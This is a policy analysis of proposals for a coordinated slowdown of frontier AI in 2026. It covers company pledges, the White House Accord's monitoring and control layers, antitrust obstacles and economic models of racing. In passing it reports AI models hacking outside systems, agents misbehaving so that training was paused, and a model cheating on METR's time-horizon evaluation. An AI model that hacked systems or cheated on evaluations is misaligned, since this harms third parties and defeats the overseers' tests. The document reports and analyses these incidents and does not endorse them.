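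In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about how more capable AI might go wrong. He now thinks developers could learn a great deal from the models they have. If he is right, a joint slowdown is worth more than it was in 2023, even though rivalry is more intense.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
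2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down. Their agreement makes it easier for them to trust each other, but it does not commit any of them to slowing down. Trump objected that China might catch up, which for now removed the government support that Amodei's second step needed.

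On 29 September Trump and six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for the companies. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour and prevent it from hacking other systems.
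- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense. The Accord does not limit the speed of development. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices.

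Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. This gives reason to doubt the first two layers, which rely on a company listening to its own staff. Auditors and regular meetings could still become useful for a later slowdown, because they would give rivals some independent information about one another.

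### Talks with China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but not a slowdown. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

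An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Like the 1963 test ban treaty, it would benefit both countries however fast they were racing.

### What binds, and what others have to do

In his second essay, in November, Amodei called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei also called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

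This is a noticeable change of emphasis from June, when Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause. The two positions are compatible if the pause is an emergency measure and pacing is the normal policy. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

The table separates what companies and their staff took on themselves in 2026 from what they wanted others to do.

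| Date | Text or action | What it commits its authors to | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic Institute's report | Slowing down only if others do | Developers in several countries should agree to stop on the same terms |
| July | Employees' statement | Nothing | The US government should support work on ways to slow down |
| August | OpenAI's pause | Two weeks without part of its training, and a longer delay to its largest run | Nothing, since it did not depend on rivals |
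| September | Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Governments should require the same of rivals and help to coordinate the pace |
| September | White House Accord | Four layers of control, with no legal force | Nothing, though laws might follow |
| November | Amodei's second essay | Early voluntary steps towards his five elements | Lawmakers should make the five elements compulsory |

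Only OpenAI's pause stopped any training, and it resulted from an accident and a worrying test, not from an agreement. The commitments in the other rows mostly concern inspection and control, which companies can carry out without stopping.

### What a conditional pause must specify

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if named rivals verifiably stop too. The 2026 proposals leave most of the terms of such a pause open. Developers would have to settle five points to know whether they were keeping the agreement.

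- The trigger. A pause could begin on a fixed date, after an accident, or when a model reaches some level of capability. Capability sounds like the most sensible choice but is hard to measure. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it had to decide whether the threshold counts as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. It decided that it does not. Rivals with billions of dollars at stake would probably argue about many such cases.

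- The members. Anthropic's condition of several labs in several countries doesn't settle which ones. Requiring all of China's dozens of competitive developers to join would make agreement almost impossible. A smaller group might be enough if companies outside it lack the chips to overtake, or rely on members' models for some of their own progress. The members would then need a rule for admitting a newcomer that got close.

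- Verification. During the Cold War satellites could count missile launchers, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. SiliconANGLE reports that developers could hide training runs much more easily than governments could hide missile silos. Embedded evaluators could see what a company was running, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They would help less with a secret project at another site. Even OpenAI's announced pause left people asking what evidence an outsider could check. Some suspected that a company might one day call a failed training run a safety pause, and from outside the two would look much the same.

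- The end. A fixed date is easy to check, but the safety work might not be finished by then. A condition such as "until the model is safe" could keep the pause going indefinitely if members disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI's August pause had some of each, since part of the training resumed after two weeks while the largest run had no announced restart date. An agreement would also have to allow members to resume if another member cheated, or nobody would risk joining.

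- The judge. Someone has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, whether a member has cheated, and when the pause is over. Under its current policy Anthropic would make these decisions about itself, and it warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. For the industry as a whole, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must defend the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. A judge would need a lot of discretion. For example, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a trigger set at a time horizon of 100 hours would have depended on how METR counted its cheating. Between the United States and China, there is not yet any judge that both governments have agreed to accept.

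## Does antitrust law forbid a joint slowdown?

American developers that agreed on all five of these points might break antitrust law by signing a pause agreement. That law protects competition, and a joint pause is a promise among competitors to compete less for a while. The Anthropic Institute raised the idea of a verified pause in June 2026. Felstead (2026), who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it. No court has yet ruled on a pause in AI development, so companies and their critics are arguing from older cases about very different industries.

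### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most contracts, since a bakery that promises its bread to one café can't sell the same bread to another. Courts therefore judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves ("per se") and don't consider the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

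If two bakeries share a delivery van, a court would weigh the savings against any loss of competition. But if they agree to each bake 100 fewer loaves a day, they break the law, even if they sincerely believe the town eats too much bread. Courts are this strict because a joint cut in supply usually raises prices, just as price fixing does.

A joint pause looks more like the agreement about loaves than the one about the van, because Felstead's definition of an output restriction includes agreements to limit the development of products. Developers could reply that existing models would stay on sale, so customers would lose improvements but not access, but the pause would still limit development.

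The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue to enforce antitrust law. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss.

### Football and engineers

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason to this limit because, in college sport, some restraints, such as rules on the number of players, are "essential if the product is to be available at all". The NCAA still lost, since colleges could play football without limiting broadcasts.

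Developers could argue that safe frontier AI is also a product that can't exist unless rivals agree on the pace. But they already sell frontier models, and call them safe enough to release, without any such agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) mentions another argument, that courts may hesitate to condemn outright a kind of agreement they have rarely seen. An agreement to pause AI development would be new. However, the Court in the NCAA case expressly did not rely on a lack of experience with the arrangement before it, and a judge might see a pause as a familiar agreement among rivals to supply less.

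Even if the per se rule did not apply to a pause, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would make it hard to defend on safety grounds. The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not ask a court to find its own competition too dangerous.

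Under the ruling, a court applying the rule of reason can weigh only an agreement's benefits to competition, and preventing a catastrophe isn't obviously one. Developers would have to present safety as something customers buy, which poorly describes protection against biological weapons.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. The second reason seems weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The size of the danger is a better distinction, but the Court did not say that a big enough danger would have changed its answer.

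The Court held that Congress should decide whether price competition between engineers was harmless. Because the Court didn't settle that question, the case is no evidence against the claim that rivalry makes developers reckless.

### Three ways to pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

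1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

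Suppose developer A's new model fails a test because it gives real help with making a biological weapon, while developers B and C are training similar models. If B and C stop training, the legal risk depends on what made them stop.

The antitrust risk is low if B and C read A's announcement and each decides separately to stop, perhaps under public pressure. A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, and rivals don't form one merely by watching each other and behaving alike. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 carried even less risk because nobody else stopped.

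The risk is higher if A, B and C have each signed a contract with the same outside auditor, promising to stop work if their own model fails or if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. B would then have to stop if A's model failed, even though A and B have no contract with each other. Courts sometimes treat separate contracts with one go-between as a single conspiracy among the rivals. Felstead considers this design easier to defend than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. The companies would then have little chance to time a pause to suit their profits.

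A formal agreement, in which A, B and C sign one contract to commission the tests, notify each other of failures and jointly stop work, carries the most risk. A court could easily see this as rivals agreeing to restrict output, and condemn it without hearing about biological weapons.

The legally safest design is also the least reliable. In the assurance game, B should stop only if it is confident that A and C will too, and a press release gives it little reason for confidence. A signed promise, a duty to report failures, inspections and a penalty for cheating would give it much more. But as Felstead points out, these features also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. A plaintiff could attach the contract to the complaint instead of searching emails for signs of a conspiracy, as plaintiffs normally have to do.

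### The agencies' inquiry

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines for companies on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

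Several submitters asked for protection for AI safety work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wanted a "safe harbour", meaning a category of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. It pointed out that Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2023. But it also endorsed a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to exclude "naked" agreements on output from any safe harbour. A naked agreement is one that serves no legitimate joint project. The proposal would probably protect companies that shared information about jailbreaks, but companies that paused together would still have to argue about whether their pause was naked.

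### The lawsuit of 18 September

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with it that day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The named plaintiffs live in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

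The complaint treats that day's public exchange as an illegal agreement, and the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. The claimed harm is that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, because subscribers pay for a service that keeps improving. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that takes the place of a company slowing down by itself, companies lobbying for regulation, or companies asking for an antitrust exemption, none of which they oppose. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control its safety through private deals.

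The plaintiffs would have to prove that the executives made commitments to each other, and expressing support for an essay is not obviously a commitment. They would also have to show that progress slowed, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since September. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a successful case might cost the companies. Suppose they have 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a six-month slowdown makes the service worth 10% less. Each subscriber loses $2 a month, so the total loss is $600 million, which the court triples to $1.8 billion. That is about nine days of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The amount is large enough to concern the companies' lawyers, but a company that truly expected a catastrophe would pay it. The calculation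 leaves out legal fees, further suits by states and the chance that a judge would order the companies to end the slowdown.

### "Moat-digging"

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

The response in Washington was mostly hostile. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. He does not generally oppose cooperation between companies, as he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Senator Josh Hawley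 said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Other senators had been more receptive. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year.

By October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for conversations. A moat is business slang for anything that protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026) similarly called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

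Whether a pause would protect the leading companies from competition depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders stopped, everyone behind them could catch up, but if a licensing system also stopped newcomers, the leaders would keep their positions and save the cost of competing. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore reasonable about an exemption combined with barriers to entry, but much less so about a pause that leaves smaller companies free to continue.

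### Four ways to deal with the law

The table compares the main proposals. Only the last two could fully protect a binding pause.

| Approach | Could it cover a binding pause? | Would it stop customers from suing? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | Probably not | No | Nobody |
| Federal guidance | Only against federal lawsuits | No | The Justice Department and the FTC |
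| An exemption by statute | Yes, if Congress wrote it that way | Yes, if complete | Congress |
| A legal duty to stop | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires | Congress |

The case for leaving the law alone is strongest for cooperation short of a pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, bodies that write technical standards already benefit from the rule of reason. But industries have long used safety standards to keep competitors out, as one expert pointed out in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists.

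Most of those specialists opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A company can, for instance, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" on whether the department would challenge it. Guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw if it turns out badly. But it can't overrule the engineers' case, and it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, so even a favourable letter would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

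Congress has relaxed antitrust law for cooperation before. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes two models:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. In the example above, subscribers would get $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk.
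- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would suit Amodei's "safety conversations", but it would let companies discuss a danger without letting them agree to stop.

The main objection to an exemption is that Congress might write it too broadly, or write rules that technology soon makes obsolete.

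A law that ordered developers to stop at a set level of capability would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. It would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together, so developers can jointly ask for such a law without an antitrust exemption. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution but sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

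### The European Union

EU law might treat a pause slightly differently. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on "technical development." But companies may defend any such agreement, and it escapes the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

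A pause would struggle to meet these conditions. The EU's special exemption for joint research, which Felstead quotes, is based on the expectation that consumers will gain from new products and quicker launches, the opposite of what a pause offers. The EU's antitrust chief has also said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce their risks, so companies don't need a private agreement to hold each other to that.

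### A barrier or an excuse?

Antitrust law is a barrier to the verified joint pause that Anthropic described in June. Few general counsels would approve such a contract after the September lawsuit, even if they expected the suit to fail. A developer that does not fear falling behind could therefore still refuse to sign because of legal advice, so a refusal is weaker evidence of intense rivalry than it seems.

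Antitrust law explains much less of what developers do separately. It didn't stop OpenAI from pausing its training or Anthropic from letting in outside evaluators, and it wasn't Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may be why they used only models they had already released, but they may equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from each other.

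A company that expects the government to refuse an exemption also risks little by asking for one. A developer that wanted to show it was serious could send the Justice Department a specific plan, with a trigger, an independent auditor and an end date, and ask for a business review letter. The department publishes its answers, so outsiders could see whether the law or the developer was preventing a joint slowdown.

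## Would weaker competition lower all the risky choices together?

If race intensity is a strong common cause, a law that let developers slow down together, or another government measure that reduced what they lose by being late, should make all four choices less risky at once. An economic model of AI developers and a large study of biologists suggest that people would work more slowly and carefully under weaker competition. But neither deals with autonomous agents, and some ways of weakening rivalry could increase their use.

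### A model of three developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a period in which AI increasingly develops itself, from when it can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Each also devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

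A developer that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5. But a catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of all three. Going slower lowers that risk by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability.

When the three race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability and finishes in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that maximises their joint value, they would take 69 months to finish and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. Each developer would then spend only 0.06% on capability, but would still finish because its total computing power doubles every six months.

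Gan expresses the pressure to race as the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer accepts the delay. (A 75% chance of catastrophe equals a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.) With N developers, that amount is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is impatience (0.0025 a month), κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three developers, the total is 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825. Under the common rule, the total is only r, or 0.0025, because one of the three wins the prize whatever their shared pace.

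The second term comes from the contest for the prize. The first is three times r because each developer ignores the harm that its haste does to the other two. How much of the extra risk the contest explains depends on which pressure Gan removes first:

| Chance of catastrophe in the race | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

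The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept it for a much smaller reward.

Race intensity corresponds to the contest, but developers would still ignore the harm even if none of them minded finishing last. So even in a model built around a race, between about a third and a little over half of the avoidable risk comes from that ignored harm.

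### What would slow them down

The table shows how other changes affect the model, starting from the race with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Change | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Two developers | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Speed matters half as much for the prize | 8% | 29 | 49% |
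| One developer almost stops | 35% at the other two | About 20 for the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety | 75% | About 16 | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The results for different numbers of developers assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on how many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own danger, developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

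Open publication works as well as the common rule if every developer immediately shares every finding about capability. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer is fully exposed to the danger its own research adds. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research secret, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. DeepSeek, for example, had R1 to itself before it published the weights.

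When one developer almost stops, its rivals slow down a little, but this brings only 27% of the benefit of a common rule. The White House Accord does not limit speed, so in the model it would not slow the race. Its audits could still lead developers to do more safety work. If they raised every developer's safety share to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one developer almost stopped. But the developers would also race faster, because each step would be less dangerous. More safety work and a faster pace can therefore go together, which we would not expect if race intensity were a simple common cause of risky choices.

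### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share.

The contest's large share is therefore partly a result of how the model is designed. Impatience and ignored harm explain 0.0075 of the 0.0825, and the model assigns the rest to the contest. If real developers hurry because they doubt the danger or because investors expect growth, this method would wrongly count those motives as rivalry.

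In the model, if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, impatience and disregard for harm are enough to make developers spend more than half their computing power on capability, even without competition. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates are not for this particular scenario.

The model also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers choose 50%. Going slower means spending longer with dangerous models, and with a shorter period this offsets more of the benefit of extra safety research. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, slowing down would only add risk.

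In Gan's model, each developer also chooses one pace for the whole period, so it can't react to its rivals as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan fixes the amount of safety research and leaves out income from customers. Gan's model is therefore about pace, and doesn't show whether developers would choose to test more or build fewer agents.

### Biologists who feared being second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how competition affects the real work of structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get more credit for publishing first. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, calculates how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data, so scientists can't exaggerate the quality of their work.

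Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how often others would cite its structure. They then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th) in 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories. Promising proteins were over 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

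Promising proteins might be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for the other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear a rival. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and quality fell much less than at the other laboratories. The difference between the two kinds of laboratory suggests that competition shortened the work by over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

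A more direct comparison gives less clear evidence. Scientists who turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner, but their work was not measurably worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the race they expect, which the record of actual races measures poorly. This explanation is plausible and fits the definition of race intensity as an expectation.

They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. On average, those who read that a competing team was very likely said they would spend 11 months on it, compared with 17 months for those who read that one was unlikely. But the first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Researchers in other fields mostly answered similarly. Competition changed the schedule much more than the list of checks, as when OpenAI kept its framework tests for GPT-4o but fitted them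 into a week.

The publicly funded groups were also faster overall, taking 0.6 years on average compared with 1.7 for the other groups. This was partly because they wanted to release data quickly and often wrote no paper. People with little fear of rivals can therefore still work fast if they have another reason to.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can similarly repair a faulty chatbot, but it can't undo a catastrophe.

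### Four ways to weaken rivalry

The main policies would affect different choices.

| Policy | What it should make less risky | What it mostly leaves alone | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | Release dates and testing | Demand for agents, and resistance to a pause because of China | Concentration of power |
| A common rule on pace | Release dates, testing and resistance to a pause | Sales of agents that already exist | Secret research, and rules that favour established companies |
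| A smaller prize | All four, to some extent | Agents that are profitable anyway | Funding for safety research |
| A larger American lead | The US government's resistance to a pause | Release dates, testing and agents, as long as American companies compete | Caution in China, and concentration of power in one country |

Cutting developers from three to two substantially lowers the risk in Gan's model, but the model keeps each developer's computing power the same. If two companies merged and pooled their chips, their research would go about 41% faster at the same share of spending. Boeing also made risky choices with only one major competitor. A merger would leave worried researchers with fewer places to go and put powerful AI under the control of fewer people.

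A common rule would most directly slow AI development, but it could increase the use of agents. In the model, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 45% to about 95%. Companies could use that capacity to run many more of today's agents, even as the next generation arrived later.

China limits how long an American rule could last. Abu Baker argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for a month without risking their lead. Lifland replies to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, so China would probably have to take part. Both could be right, because Abu Baker is considering a month and Lifland many years. In Gan's model, even a 12-month delay leaves a 47% risk, and Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average.

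Who writes the rule also matters. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf also expects evaluators inside companies to be ineffective unless a government requires and enforces their work, as it does with bank supervisors.

Shrinking the prize for winning comes closest to weakening the common cause. A tax on enormous profits would shrink it, as would a pledge to share those profits, which Bova and colleagues model. Making it easier for customers to switch between companies would also make an early lead less valuable in the long run. But a company would then lose customers sooner whenever a rival launched something better, so it might hurry its next release.

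Export controls could give American developers more time, but this would help only if they used it for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, only the leader waits, and the firm behind always races. A larger American lead could therefore leave Chinese developers just as hurried. Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. The controls also don't reduce competition between OpenAI and Google, which probably influenced the release of GPT-5.2 more than China did.

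### Pressures that would remain

A developer without rivals would still have reasons to hurry. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). A company that has leased a data centre has to pay for it even if it stops training models. Rivalry probably encouraged many of these commitments, but weakening it now would not cancel them.

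OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to list their shares. Mills reports that they face pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. Investors would want growth even from a company with no competitors. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine, but points out that it hasn't led him to delay Anthropic's listing.

Chips that serve customers can't be used for safety research at the same time. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), cites Anthropic's statement to investors that demand for computing power has usually exceeded supply. In the paper's model, a single developer moves chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months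 of service. A monopolist could do this more easily than a company whose customers might leave, but it would still give up revenue.

People may also be impatient for AI's benefits. The common rule would delay the end of Gan's scenario by more than four years, and some patients might die waiting for a cure. The rule maximises only the companies' value, so it leaves out the harm that either the delay or a catastrophe could do to everyone else.

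This last omission points to another cause of thin testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many harms from AI fall on people outside the company that develops it. Developers therefore have too little reason to prevent those harms. If all the developers merged, the new company would account for the harm they used to do to one another, but not for harm to the public.

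### What has changed since September 2026

The executives' agreement in September did not reduce the disadvantage of being late, so their conduct since then is only a weak test of what less rivalry would do. There was also a lull at the frontier before they agreed. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the lull to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that no formal agreement had caused it.

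- Autonomous agents. There is no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new agents in the autumn, and OpenAI offered Dots to many more subscribers in December.

- Safety testing. The picture is mixed. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators and other companies have promised outside audits, but Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. More people are checking the companies' work, but this doesn't show that they have more time to do it.

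- Releases. These continued. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but by 3 December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the latest frontier model, according to Zvi (2026), in *AI #197*. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. A commenter on Abu Baker's post calculated that an American model had first passed its score on Epoch AI's index exactly six months earlier.

- Resistance to a pause. This has softened only for short, partial pauses. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents misbehaved, as it had in August, so accidents explain its pauses better than weaker rivalry does. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly for fear of authoritarian states. Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing,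 American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to in order to stay ahead.
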